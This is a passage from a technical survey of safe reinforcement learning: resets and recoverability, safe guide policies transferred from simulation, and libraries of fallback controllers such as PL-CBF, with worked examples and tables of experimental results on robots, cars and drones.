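Recoverability depends on the rewards the agent can still earn, so a missing path back matters only when it leaves the agent worse off. If a door locks behind the robot and the next room offers equally good work, the environment is recoverable. The environment is irrecoverable if the robot can earn nothing at the foot of the stairs. Dai's everyday example of a harmless irreversible change is mixing cream into coffee.

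Dai then adds an action called RESET, which always returns the agent to its initial state and earns no reward. The agent chooses when to use it, whereas in CISR a reset happens when the agent enters one of the teacher's trigger states. RESET will not be available after training, so Dai assumes that having it does not raise the gain of the initial state. Under that assumption, the best policy in training never resets, so it still works without RESET.

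This assumption excludes tasks in which resets are useful in themselves. A machine that wears out may produce more in the long run if somebody services it regularly, and an agent trained with that service would learn to depend on it. Dai treats such tasks separately, as a trade-off between the ordinary reward and a second reward of −1 for each reset.

The thesis adapts an existing algorithm, UCRL2, which tries untested actions because it assumes they are as good as the evidence allows. Unmodified, UCRL2 would keep trying RESET to find out what it does. Dai's version, Reset-UCRL, has this information from the start. In a small simulated environment, it earned more reward and used fewer resets than two versions of the original. It also never reset while in the best part of the environment. The thesis shows only typical runs, all with the same random seed, and calls the results preliminary.

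Dai explains that the resets are there because an agent cannot learn from experience how to behave well in a state it cannot revisit. Earlier methods without resets instead had to assume detailed knowledge of the possible environments, so that the agent could avoid anything that might be fatal.

### Counting each reset as a loss

Nguyen and Cheng use "reset-free" for an agent that learns to need fewer resets, rather than one that never needs any. They write that avoiding resets completely is impossible in most settings without prior knowledge. In their model, each episode begins where the last one ended. If the agent enters a state that would normally require human help, it receives no more reward in that episode, and somebody moves it to a state from which it can continue.

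They measure two quantities over *K* episodes. *Regret* is the reward the agent has lost compared with the best policy that never needs a reset. The other is the number of resets:

Resets(*K*) = Σ P(reset in episode *k*)

They design an algorithm for which both quantities grow at most in proportion to √*K*, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the total number of resets grows at this rate, an agent that needs 20 in its first 100 episodes will need 200 in its first 10,000. The share of episodes that end in a reset drops from 20% to 2%, but the total keeps rising, and even one reset is too many for a machine that nobody can reach.

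The bound is also very loose for practical numbers. Over *K* episodes of *H* steps, in an environment with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, it is roughly √(|*S*|³|*A*|³*H*⁴*K*). The grid with the stairwell has 20 cells and 4 actions. If each episode lasts 10 steps, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below one reset per episode only after about five billion episodes. The bound guarantees that the agent eventually improves, but we can't use it to predict how many times somebody will have to fetch the robot.

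Even this result requires a safe way forward from the start of every episode (Assumption 3.1). Nguyen and Cheng show that having one only from the first state would not be enough. If the winch sets the robot down after its first fall on a ledge from which every move leads into the stairwell, the robot will fall in every later episode, whatever it has learned. A good reset state therefore matters as much here as in CISR.

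### Keeping to a limit without starting over

A constrained learner normally adjusts its policy and its penalty using results measured from the same initial state, which requires a restart before every measurement. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the agent measure from its current state instead. Measuring from different states is a problem in principle, because a change that helps from one state may do harm from another.

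They prove that the two usually agree if the agent soon forgets where it began. Let *G*₀ be the direction of change that most improves the policy from the initial state *s*₀, and *G*ₖ the same for the agent's present state. The overlap between them satisfies:

*G*₀ · *G*ₖ ≥ ‖*G*₀‖ ( ‖*G*₀‖ − 2*D*Δ )

Here Δ is the difference between the states the agent tends to visit from the two starting points, and *D* limits how much any one state can affect the direction. If Δ is small enough, the right-hand side is positive, and a small step along *G*ₖ also improves the policy from *s*₀. Near the best policy, *G*₀ shrinks, so Δ has to be even smaller for this to hold.

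The proof that Δ can be small assumes that the environment is ergodic under every policy the agent may use and that the agent looks far enough ahead. If the effect of the starting point fades within about 50 steps, a discount γ of about 0.99 keeps Δ at or below 0.5.

In a simulation, an agent had to cross a square area with circular obstacles that it did not know about. It began with a large penalty for entering them and reached its goal after about 750 steps, without a restart. Throughout, it spent more than 99% of its time outside the obstacles, as required. This result is encouraging, but the theory does not fully explain it, because the simulation used a discount of 0.95. With that discount, the proof keeps Δ at or below 0.5 only if the starting point stops mattering within about 8 steps, which is hard to imagine for an agent that takes hundreds of steps to cross the area.

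The simulated obstacles also do no damage, so an agent that drives into one receives a penalty and drives out again. A safety level of 99% permits 7 unsafe steps in 750, but in the room with the stairwell, one unsafe step is enough to end the run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say they have dealt with only one of two problems in learning safely. The agent can learn a safe policy without restarts, but they do not guarantee that it is safe while it learns.

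None of these approaches solves the case where the agent cannot restart and its mistakes can be permanent. Dai and Nguyen and Cheng allow permanent mistakes but keep a reset available during learning. Chen et al. and Calvo-Fullana et al. remove the restarts but assume that the agent can always recover.

### A soft robot that learned in one run

A physical robot can learn in one continuous run if its surroundings make recovery possible. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a hexagonal platform on six flexible 3D-printed struts, each driven by a motor. The robot had to tilt the platform so that a sliding puck stopped at a target. It had no simulator or earlier data, and nobody reset it during a run.

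Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning and another method that learns a model of the platform both consistently learned to balance the puck at the centre in under 15 minutes. SAC, which learns no such model, could not do so in that time and was still unreliable after five times as many steps.

In other runs, the researchers cut through three of the six struts with bolt cutters halfway through training. The robot kept learning without a reset and eventually balanced the puck almost as well as an undamaged robot. The ability to adapt was more useful here than the ability to reset, because a restart would not have repaired the struts.

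Balancing the puck at any chosen point was harder. The puck often got stuck in a corner, where it hardly moved and the robot learned almost nothing. Avtges and colleagues write that this can be "catastrophic" for learning in a single run. They solved the problem with a curriculum in which the targets start near the centre and spread over the whole platform during the first half of training. After about two and three quarter hours of training, maximum diffusion brought the puck to within 4.4 centimetres of the target on average. Without the curriculum, the robot could not learn the task reliably, if at all.

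Like CISR's teacher, this curriculum starts with an easier version of the task. But it makes the task easier by changing the target instead of rescuing the learner, so it needs no reset controller. The curriculum makes the puck less likely to get stuck but doesn't help free it once it is stuck.

Walls around the platform also prevent the worst mistake, which is letting the puck fall off. Engineers supplied a simple geometric model that turns a desired tilt into commands for the six motors, so the robot had to learn two controls instead of six. The experiment shows that learning in one run is possible on real hardware, even when the robot is seriously damaged, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which a single error is final.

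### Rescue without a restart

The argument so far has an important gap, because a rescue doesn't have to return the agent to the start. If a controller leaves the agent in a state where it can continue the task, the agent doesn't need to restart.

In the 50-step task, a one-step reset makes the agent repeat one step after each trigger. The agent then always finishes in a single attempt, taking about 51 steps on average. Even if one rescue in ten ends the mission, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 36% when every trigger is final.

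Some controllers of this kind are already used outside the laboratory, such as the stall prevention systems that Turchetta and colleagues mention. When an aircraft is about to stall, such a system can lower the nose so that the aircraft gains speed and continues its flight instead of starting over.

The ban on restarts rules out returns to the start and rescues that depend on laboratory equipment, but it does not rule out every library of controllers. Outside the laboratory, each controller has to work with the agent's own motors and sensors and reach a state from which the mission can continue before the danger becomes unavoidable. Such a state may exist only briefly, so a controller that was safe in training may not be safe now. A library of fallback policies addresses this by testing each policy against the agent's present state at run time.

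## A safe guide trained in the laboratory and carried into the real task

Outside the laboratory there is no winch, so the robot has to protect itself. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) describe a method called SaGui, for "safe guide", which uses two policies. The guide learns to behave safely in a laboratory or a simulator, where its mistakes do no harm. It then protects the second policy, the student, while the student learns the real task. The same researchers had presented the idea in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

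### A guide that doesn't know the task

In the laboratory, the guide receives a penalty whenever it does something unsafe. It receives no reward for the task, because the task may still be unknown. In the room with the stairwell, it would learn to keep clear of the edge without being trained on the robot's task of reaching a door. One guide can therefore serve many students with different tasks.

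A guide that only has to avoid costs could stand still, and the student would learn nothing useful from it. Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the guide for choosing varied actions, but a robot can vary its actions while jittering in one spot. Adding a reward for the distance the robot moves in each time step worked better. This reward doesn't directly encourage exploration, since a robot driving in fast circles would earn it too, but in the experiments, guides trained with it covered more of the map.

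The guide learns with SAC and a Lagrange multiplier, so it will probably violate its safety constraint early in training, which is acceptable only in the laboratory.

### Pulling the student toward the guide

The guide cannot do the real task, because it has no input that tells it where the door is. Yang and colleagues therefore train a new policy, the student, which receives the real reward plus a term for resembling the guide:

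*r*′ = *r* + β log( *g*(*a* | *s*) / π(*a* | *s*) )

Here *g* and π are the probabilities with which the guide and the student choose action *a* in state *s*. The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier on the student's costs, so the guide's influence on the student decreases as the student becomes safe.

Suppose the robot is just above the stairwell, where the student drives down 50% of the time and the guide does so 1% of the time. With a β of 2, the extra term for driving down is −7.8 points. If the student turns left 50% of the time and the guide does so 60% of the time, the term for turning left is 0.4 points. When β has dropped to 0.1, the two terms are −0.4 and 0.02, so the student's behaviour depends mainly on the real reward.

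### The guide takes over after the first cost

The student is still dangerous early in training, so SaGui also decides which policy controls the robot. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues call *control-switch*, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode as soon as the student incurs a cost.

The guide is a reset controller whose trigger states are the unsafe states themselves. It has no fixed reset distribution because it has to drive the robot to safety with the robot's own motors.

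The student also learns from the steps that the guide chose. Because the student might have acted differently, the program weights each of these steps by π/*g*, the student's probability of choosing the action divided by the guide's, and keeps the weight between 0.1 and 2. If the student would have chosen the action with a probability of 30% and the guide chose it with 60%, the step gets a weight of 0.5. The program stores the student's steps and the guide's steps separately and draws three quarters of its training samples from the student's.

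Yang and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, *linear-decay*, in which the guide starts in control and the probability of using it shrinks at a fixed rate, regardless of how safe the student has become.

### Why a safe guide should stay safe

The theorem behind SaGui concerns the guide acting alone. It makes three assumptions:

1. The robot has the same actions in the laboratory and in the real task.
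2. The laboratory's cost limit is no higher than the real one (*d*ˡᵃᵇ ≤ *d*ʳᵉᵃˡ).
3. A function Ξ translates each real state into a laboratory state, and real states with the same translation have the same expected future cost.

In the experiments, Ξ removes the sensor readings for the goal, so the guide receives the same input in any two real states that differ only in where the door is.

The proof also relies on how the paper constructs the laboratory task. Its costs and transition probabilities are averages of the real ones, taken over all the real states that look the same to the guide. Imagine a run in which the guide spends its first *T* steps in the laboratory and the rest in the real task. If *T* is 0, the whole run is real. Adding one laboratory step at the beginning replaces a real state with an average over its look-alikes. By assumption 3 they all have the same expected future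 cost, so the average equals that cost too and nothing changes. Repeating the argument covers any number of laboratory steps. With *Q* for the guide's expected total cost after action *a* in state *s*, this gives:

*Q*ʳᵉᵃˡ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*ˡᵃᵇ(Ξ(*s*), *a*) ≤ *d*ˡᵃᵇ ≤ *d*ʳᵉᵃˡ

The first inequality holds because the guide is safe in the laboratory, and the second is assumption 2.

Yang and colleagues state assumption 3 for every possible policy, but their own example doesn't satisfy it. A student that heads for the door runs a higher risk when the door is behind the stairwell, even if the guide can't tell the difference. The proof only requires the assumption to hold for policies that ignore the door, as the guide does.

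### A heavier robot with weaker brakes

The theorem fails if the laboratory's physics differ from those of the real task. Suppose a 10-kilogram robot moves toward the stairwell at 1 metre per second and brakes with a force of 50 newtons. Its stopping distance is *mv*²/(2*F*), or 10 centimetres. The guide has learned to brake 20 centimetres from the edge, which leaves 10 centimetres to spare.

In the real building, the robot carries a load that brings it to 15 kilograms, and its worn brakes supply only 25 newtons. It now needs 30 centimetres to stop and goes over the edge. The actions, the cost limit and the sensors are unchanged, and the position of the door still has no effect on the guide's risk, so all three numbered assumptions can hold. But the laboratory is no longer an average of the real task, so the first equality in the proof is false.

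Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the costs or the robot's typical paths change, the laboratory may provide no useful safety information.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot must reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. It perceives the relative positions of objects but not its own location. Each unsafe step incurs a safety cost of 1, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

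| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Only the robot's start | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal as well | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | The goal and all obstacles as well | 25 |

Every method was run with 10 random seeds. Two baselines, CPO and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, learned from scratch. Two more were the same algorithms, first trained on the guide's movement reward. The fifth baseline, expert guided policy optimisation (EGPO), uses an expert that can already do the real task. In the adapted version used here, the expert takes over after unsafe actions and keeps control until the end of the episode.

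Only EGPO and SaGui with control-switch stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Both let a safe policy finish the episode after a violation. The methods that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early, and in the dynamic environment they never became safe. Training the students beforehand helped little and sometimes made the results worse, even though these students had goal sensors from the start and SaGui's guide did not. SaGui with linear-decay failed to keep the robot safe in the two harder environments.

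EGPO earned high rewards from the start because of its expert, but its student was not safe without the expert. SaGui's control-switch was the only method whose student learned to act safely and perform well on its own in all three environments.

The researchers then tested SaGui in the static environment, changing one part at a time. Without the movement reward, the guide was still safe, but its student needed more practice. Keeping the pull toward the guide constant, or reducing it on a fixed schedule, also slowed the student without making training less safe. When the student always had control, it exceeded the limit early in training but ended up safe. When the guide always had control, training was safe, but the student never learned a policy that was both safe and effective. In this environment, letting the guide take control kept early training safe, and the pull toward the guide mainly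 saved time.

These results leave out the guide's own training, including all of its violations. Yang and colleagues argue that this training becomes negligible once many tasks share one guide. But if the guide is trained on a real laboratory robot and used for only one task, its training could cause most of the damage.

### What the cost limit permits

A robot can stay within the limit and still have accidents. In the dynamic environment, the limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot with no unsafe steps in 24 episodes and 625 in the 25th would meet it exactly. Such a limit may be acceptable when the hazard is a patch of wet floor, but not when it is a stairwell.

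The guide also takes over after the first cost, which in the room with the stairwell is the fall. Recovery RL instead acts when it predicts danger. SaGui's designer could make the guide take over earlier by assigning a cost to the cells around the stairwell, but somebody would then have to mark the area around every danger, as in CISR.

The theorem doesn't cover this handover. Yang and colleagues say their training "basically" ensures that the guide stays within the limit even when it starts from an unsafe state. That depends on the guide having practised in such states, and a cautious guide may never have reached the edge as fast as a reckless student does.

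Control-switch also depends on restarts. If an early student has a 2% chance of incurring a cost at each step, it has control for about 50 steps on average, and the guide has control for the other 950 steps of the episode. The student regains control only when a new episode begins, so in one continuous run it would lose control permanently at its first cost. It could still learn from the guide's actions, but that was not enough in the experiment where the guide always had control.

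The restart is less necessary in SaGui than in CISR's reset to start. An unsafe step in Safety Gym doesn't end the episode, so the restart is not there to rescue the robot. A designer could instead return control to the student once the guide has brought the robot to a safe place. Yang and colleagues did not test this rule, and it would not help when the guide cannot get the robot to safety.

### Guides that practise with disturbances

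Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), two of whom had worked on SaGui, address changed physics in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They write that earlier guarantees, including SaGui's, rest on the "strong assumption" that everything relevant to safety works the same way in both environments, and they expect most practical applications to violate it.

Their method disturbs the guide's actions in the laboratory so that it learns to leave a margin. One version mixes random noise into each action:

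action = (1 − α) × guide's choice + α × noise

Another method replaces the noise with actions chosen by an adversary that tries to make the guide violate its safety constraints. A third rewards the guide for acting more randomly. A robot that has practised with unreliable steering and brakes, for example, should stop further from the edge.

The paper's theorem covers real physics that can be any member of a bounded set. For some distance δ, a guide that is safe under all physics within δ of the laboratory's is also safe in the real task. In the proof, δ is large enough to reach every member of the set, so the result is almost true by definition. It gives a designer little practical help because the required δ depends on the real physics, which nobody knows during training. A larger α makes the guide safe over a larger δ, but the exact relation is known only in special cases. If δ is very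 large, there may be no safe guide.

Zubia and colleagues therefore measured the effect by varying the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their laboratory values, in 64 combinations. The table compares guides trained without noise, as in SaGui, with guides trained at an α of 0.29.

| Laboratory task | Cost limit | No noise: average cost | No noise: worst cost | With noise: average cost | With noise: worst cost |
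|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 18.1 | 95.7 |
| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 168.2 | 859.0 |

The original guarantee can fail badly: guides trained without noise had worst-case costs of 21 to 161 times the limit. Training with noise solved the problem in the simplest task, reduced it in the second and made it worse in the third. Other amounts of noise did better in the third task, but the lowest worst-case cost was still 89.7. Zubia and colleagues warn that the figures come from one batch of guides, so they don't show which amount of noise is best.

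A guide that is safe by itself may still protect a student badly. The noise-trained guide from the one-hazard task had a worst-case cost of only 3.2. When it guided a student whose policy was random, the student's cost in the first round of training was on average 19% lower than without a guide, but almost three times as high under the least favourable physics. One possible reason is that a very cautious guide may hardly move when it takes over inside a hazard, where every further step adds to the cost.

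Zubia and colleagues found that a student that always chose the same action in the same state was much more likely to get into states from which no guide could rescue it, which made control-switch "completely ineffective". They reduced the problem by adding a lot of noise to the student's actions.

Students also trained to completion in the five-hazard task, with the mass increased by half and the friction halved. The robot was safe from the start of training with the noise-trained guide, but not with the guide trained by SaGui's method. The comparison involves only one guide of each kind, but it shows that safe transfer to different physics is possible.

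### Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

Noise is an indirect way to prepare for unfamiliar physics. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, calculate how much a simulator's errors could add to the real cost:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γ / (1 − γ)) × *L* × average error per step

Here *L* is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. Suppose moving the robot by 1 centimetre changes its expected future cost by at most 0.02, and the simulator misplaces the robot by half a centimetre per step. With a γ of 0.99, the bound allows the real cost to be up to 0.99 higher than the simulated one, which is nearly the cost of a whole fall if each fall has a cost of 1.

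A simulator's error is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR runs many simulators with different physical settings and penalizes the agent wherever their predictions disagree. Policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits on two physical robots. The guarantee holds only if the real environment is close to the simulated ones. If every simulator assumes good brakes, for example, their predictions can agree and still be wrong for worn brakes.

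A limit on average cost is also easier to transfer than a requirement to stay safe at every step. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study the stricter requirement. Their drone learns in a simplified model in which it reaches any commanded tilt at once, whereas the full system needs a controller to get there. They prove that the probability of staying safe for the whole flight is at least:

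1 − δ − *L*(*e*₀ + β*D*) / (1 − α)

In this formula, δ is the permitted risk in the simplified model, *e*₀ is the initial error in tilt, and *D* limits the total change in the commands over the flight. The controller determines α, the share of an error that remains after one step, and β, the error that each change of command adds. *L* measures how strongly a wrong tilt affects the flight path. If δ is 0.01, *L* is 0.1, *e*₀ is 0.05, *D* is 0.5 and both α and β are 0.5, the drone has at least a 93% chance of staying safe. Doubling *D* lowers this minimum to 88%, so the guarantee weakens on flights with more manoeuvres.

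### Checking a policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids relying on the simulator's accuracy. Its method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy already works in the real environment and uses that policy's records to estimate the cost of a new candidate. The candidate takes control only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is within the limit.

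The records come from the old policy, so the method reweights them to estimate the candidate's costs. If the old policy drives along the edge 10% of the time and the candidate would do so 30% of the time, costs that follow this choice count three times. The weights multiply, so after ten such choices a cost would count about 59,000 times. Evaluating a candidate that differs a lot from the old policy therefore takes far more data.

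Each repeated test gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck, so Dejavu limits the probability of ever approving one. In the simplest version, a 5% limit is split into 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and so on, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow.

Dejavu could check SaGui's student before it drives alone, as long as the guide is already safe in the real building. Dejavu cannot show that the guide is safe there without running it there. It also limits only the average cost, and it assumes that the recorded runs are independent and that their starting states come from the same distribution, which normally requires restarts.

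### Taking over before the cost

SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, corrects the timing of SaGui's takeover. It also has a safe policy prepared in a simulator or from recorded data. At every step, the safe policy takes over if:

cost so far + γᵗ × *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *d*

*Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the student's proposed action and the safe policy controls it from then on. The estimate is higher where the program's models of the environment disagree. Suppose a fall costs 1 and the limit *d* is 0.01. If the student proposes a move with a 10% risk of a fall, the safe policy takes over before the robot moves, whereas SaGui's guide would take over only after the fall.

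Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof requires a safe policy that meets the limit under every plausible model, and the real environment must be among those models. In five training runs on a small physical race car, the car stayed within its limit while learning to avoid three obstacles, and its final policy earned about twice the reward of its starting policy.

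SOOPER still resets the agent to a new initial state after every episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single trajectory without resets as an open problem.

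## A library of fallback policies checked while the system runs

SaGui's guide is a single trusted policy that takes over from an untrusted one. Control engineers have used the same pairing since at least 1998, when Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented the *Simplex architecture* as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes Simplex as an unverified advanced controller that runs the machine until a monitor predicts a loss of safety and a certified backup controller takes over. Engineers only have to verify the backup, which can be much simpler. But they verify it for particular conditions, and if those change, the machine has no other fallback.

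### Fallback policies and backup policies

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single trusted controller with a library of fallback policies. Its program, the *Policy Library Control Barrier Function* (PL-CBF), sits between a controller and the machine and checks several emergency manoeuvres at every control step, many times a second. PL-CBF makes a new choice at each step, whereas CISR's teacher picks an intervention for a whole stage of training.

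PL-CBF could supervise a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but Kim and colleagues tested it only with conventional programs, such as one that steers toward a series of waypoints.

The designer of a *backup policy* has proved that it can keep the machine safe indefinitely within a certain set of states, and that from a wider set of states it reaches the first set within a fixed time without passing through danger. A *fallback policy* has no such proof. Its designer expects it to help for a few seconds, and the program simulates it from the current state to check whether it would.

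Braking is a backup policy for the robot in the room with the stairwell if it starts far enough from the edge, because a robot at rest on a level floor stays safe. In a hospital corridor with a stretcher approaching, braking is only a fallback policy, because the place where the robot stops may not be safe ten seconds later. Kim and colleagues use fallback policies because a machine that discovers its surroundings as it moves cannot easily find a set of states that will stay safe.

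### How the library changes an action

PL-CBF needs a function *h*(*x*) that is positive when state *x* is safe, such as the distance to the edge of the nearest obstacle. At each control step it does the following:

1. It simulates every policy in the library from the present state for *T* seconds, using its current model of the machine and the obstacles it can currently detect.
2. It finds the smallest value of *h* on each simulated path. This is the policy's safety margin, *H*ᵢ(*x*). It drops every policy whose margin is not positive.
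3. For each remaining policy, it works out which actions the machine could take now without using up the margin too fast. It drops any policy that leaves no permitted action.
4. It selects the policy with the largest set of permitted actions.
5. It carries out the permitted action that is closest to the one the controller intended.

In its simplest form, the condition in step 3 is:

d*H*ᵢ/d*t* ≥ −α*H*ᵢ

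The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. The number α sets how fast it may shrink at a given size. A function that limits the machine's actions in this way is called a control barrier function.

As long as some policy passes the checks, PL-CBF keeps the selected policy available as a fallback without executing it. If the controller's intended action already keeps that fallback available, the machine takes the action unchanged.

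The policy chosen in step 4, which allows the most actions, is not always the one that changes the intended action least. Suppose a robot in a corridor can accelerate by anything from −2 to 2 m/s² and intends to accelerate by 1. Driving on to a distant doorway would require at least 0.9, which leaves a range of 1.1. Turning into a nearby room would require at most 0.5, which leaves a range of 2.5. A rule that minimises the change would pick the distant doorway and leave the action alone. PL-CBF picks the nearby room and reduces the acceleration to 0.5, so the robot can still turn into the room.

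### A car that can no longer brake in time

A car travels at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is its speed and *b* its deceleration. On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres, so the braking policy has a margin of 5 metres.

If α is 1 per second, this margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, but at a steady speed it would shrink by 20. If braking is the selected policy, PL-CBF therefore makes the car brake at 6 m/s² or harder, even if its controller commanded it to drive on. If the obstacle were 45 metres away, the margin would be 20 metres and the car could hold its speed.

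On a slippery road the car can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop. Under a Simplex design with braking as its certified controller, the car would hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h. PL-CBF drops the braking policy in step 2 because that policy's simulated path runs into the obstacle.

A swerve can still pass the check. The car reaches the obstacle in 1.5 seconds. By steering to one side and then back with the same 4 m/s² of grip, it can move 2.25 metres sideways in that time and be pointing straight ahead again. This is enough if the car needs 2 metres to clear the obstacle and the next lane is free.

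The result depends on the model in step 1. If the program still uses a deceleration of 8 m/s², it will approve braking on the slippery road, and the car will crash. A safe guide trained in the laboratory fails in the same way when the brakes are worn. The guide has to learn new behaviour to cope, whereas PL-CBF needs only an up-to-date estimate of the grip. Producing that estimate requires sensors and software, which Kim and colleagues do not cover. They assume that the program's estimate of its surroundings is conservative.

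### When no policy passes, and when one passes too easily

Suppose the road is slippery and both neighbouring lanes are full. No policy passes, so PL-CBF carries out the one with the largest margin, even though that margin is negative. Kim and colleagues call this a "best-effort" response and do not guarantee that it keeps the machine safe.

The policy with the least negative margin may not be the least harmful. Suppose *h* is the distance to the edge of an obstacle with a 1-metre radius. A car that brakes but runs straight through the centre has a margin of −1 metre, while a car that swerves at full speed and overlaps the edge by 30 centimetres has a margin of −0.3 metres. The rule selects the swerve, although the braking car would hit the obstacle more slowly. To account for crash severity, a designer would have to include speed in *h*.

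A policy that leads to a crash can also pass the check, because the simulation stops after *T* seconds. Suppose *T* is 3 seconds and the obstacle on the slippery road is 45 metres away. After 3 seconds of braking, the simulated car has travelled 42 metres and is still moving at 8 m/s. Its margin is 3 metres, so braking passes. But the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle. PL-CBF repeats the check at every step and will soon detect the problem, but by then the car may no longer have enough space to swerve.

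A longer simulation would solve the problem in this example. In general, though, checking a policy over the next *T* seconds proves only that the machine stays safe for those *T* seconds if it follows that policy and the model is right. It does not prove that any policy will pass the check at the next step.

Backup policies allow a stronger proof. Kim and colleagues assume that each policy's margin is a valid control barrier function, so step 3 always leaves at least one permitted action. If the machine starts with a positive margin, the condition in step 3 keeps the selected policy's margin positive. That policy then passes again at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

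This guarantee holds only if the machine's dynamics and safety constraints stay the same. A new obstacle or a patch of ice voids it, and Kim and colleagues designed the library for such situations. PL-CBF then relies on having enough different manoeuvres that one of them will probably still work.

### Five simulation studies

The first study shows why one manoeuvre is not enough. A simulated vehicle moves at 2 m/s toward a round obstacle and can accelerate by at most 0.5 m/s² in each direction, so it needs 4 metres to stop. Kim and colleagues calculated every position from which some sequence of actions avoids the obstacle, then compared this region with the positions from which each safety filter succeeded. A filter that could only stop, only swerve up or only swerve down failed from some positions where another manoeuvre would have avoided the obstacle. PL-CBF had all three manoeuvres,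 and its safe region is the union of the three single-manoeuvre filters' safe regions.

The other four studies each had 100 trials per method. Model predictive shielding, gatekeeper and Backup CBF are existing filters that use one backup policy. PCBF is PL-CBF with only one fallback policy. MB-CBF has several backup policies, and PL-CBF-MI has the same library as PL-CBF. MB-CBF and PL-CBF-MI both choose the option that changes the intended action least. The table gives the percentage of trials that failed.

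| Method | Hospital robot | Car on ice | Warehouse drone | Drone among spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 96 | 73 | 77 | 100 |
| gatekeeper | 86 | 76 | 68 | 100 |
| Backup CBF | 100 | 34 | 74 | 15 |
| PCBF | 100 | 14 | 75 | 1 |
| MB-CBF | 100 | 0 | 85 | 84 |
| PL-CBF-MI | 99 | 34 | 82 | 16 |
| PL-CBF | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trial failed if the robot or car collided with something or the filter could find no permitted action. Hospital trials also failed if the robot took more than three minutes. For the car, the first four rows give the best result among three fallbacks: braking, moving left and moving right.

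In the hospital, a delivery robot shares narrow corridors with 50 moving people and two or three stretchers. The stretchers fill the corridor and travel at 3 m/s, slightly faster than the robot's top speed of 2.85 m/s. The robot can't let them pass or outrun them, so it has to enter a side room. PL-CBF's library contains policies for stopping, reversing and driving in 12 directions, and the program adds policies for entering nearby rooms as it detects their doorways. In the illustrated run, the robot waits in a room until the stretchers have gone, then continues to its goal without a restart.

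The filters with one policy were likely to fail from the start because they could only retrace the robot's route. The comparison with PL-CBF-MI is more informative because it could also use the rooms and still failed in 99 trials. This suggests that how the program chose from the library mattered at least as much here as having one. Kim and colleagues explain that a rule that minimises the immediate change tends to keep the robot on its route until it has too little time or space to escape.

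In the car study, which resembles the braking example, a car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a three-lane road and meets one or two obstacles on black ice, where friction is a quarter of its normal value. The controller has no information about the ice until the car reaches it. The best single fallback, a move to the right, failed in 14% of trials, and PCBF with braking alone failed in 78%. Neither PL-CBF nor MB-CBF failed in any trial, but MB-CBF needed 494 milliseconds for each decision, compared with 6 for PL-CBF. The car's controller updates every 50 milliseconds, so MB-CBF would be too slow to use on the computer used in the study. Kim and colleagues did not test speeds above 36 km/h.

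In the warehouse, a drone flies between waypoints among 16 fixed obstacles and 45 moving ones that it detects only at close range. The library contains a policy for stopping, one for following the waypoints and between 4 and 64 for flying in evenly spaced directions. With 4 directions, 8% of trials failed. The failure rate fell each time the number of directions doubled, to 6%, 5%, 3% and finally zero with 64. The total number of policies rose elevenfold, but computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds because the program can simulate the policies in parallel.

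A theorem in the paper shows why more directions help. Suppose some possible manoeuvre keeps a clearance of γ, and the library contains a policy whose path stays within δ of that manoeuvre. If *h* is a distance, the policy has a margin of at least γ − δ. After 10 metres of straight flight, a path can be up to 7.7 metres from the nearest of 4 evenly spaced directions but only about half a metre from the nearest of 64. The theorem doesn't give the required library size, because δ has to cover every manoeuvre the machine could make, including curved ones, and the program never calculates it.

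The last study uses a more realistic drone model and 48 moving spheres, with 14 policies and a look-ahead of only 0.75 seconds. PL-CBF succeeded in all 100 trials, but PCBF, which has a single fallback policy, succeeded in 99, so this task provides almost no evidence that a library helps. The zeros in the table also don't rule out occasional failures, because a filter that fails in 3% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure.

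### Two tests on real machines

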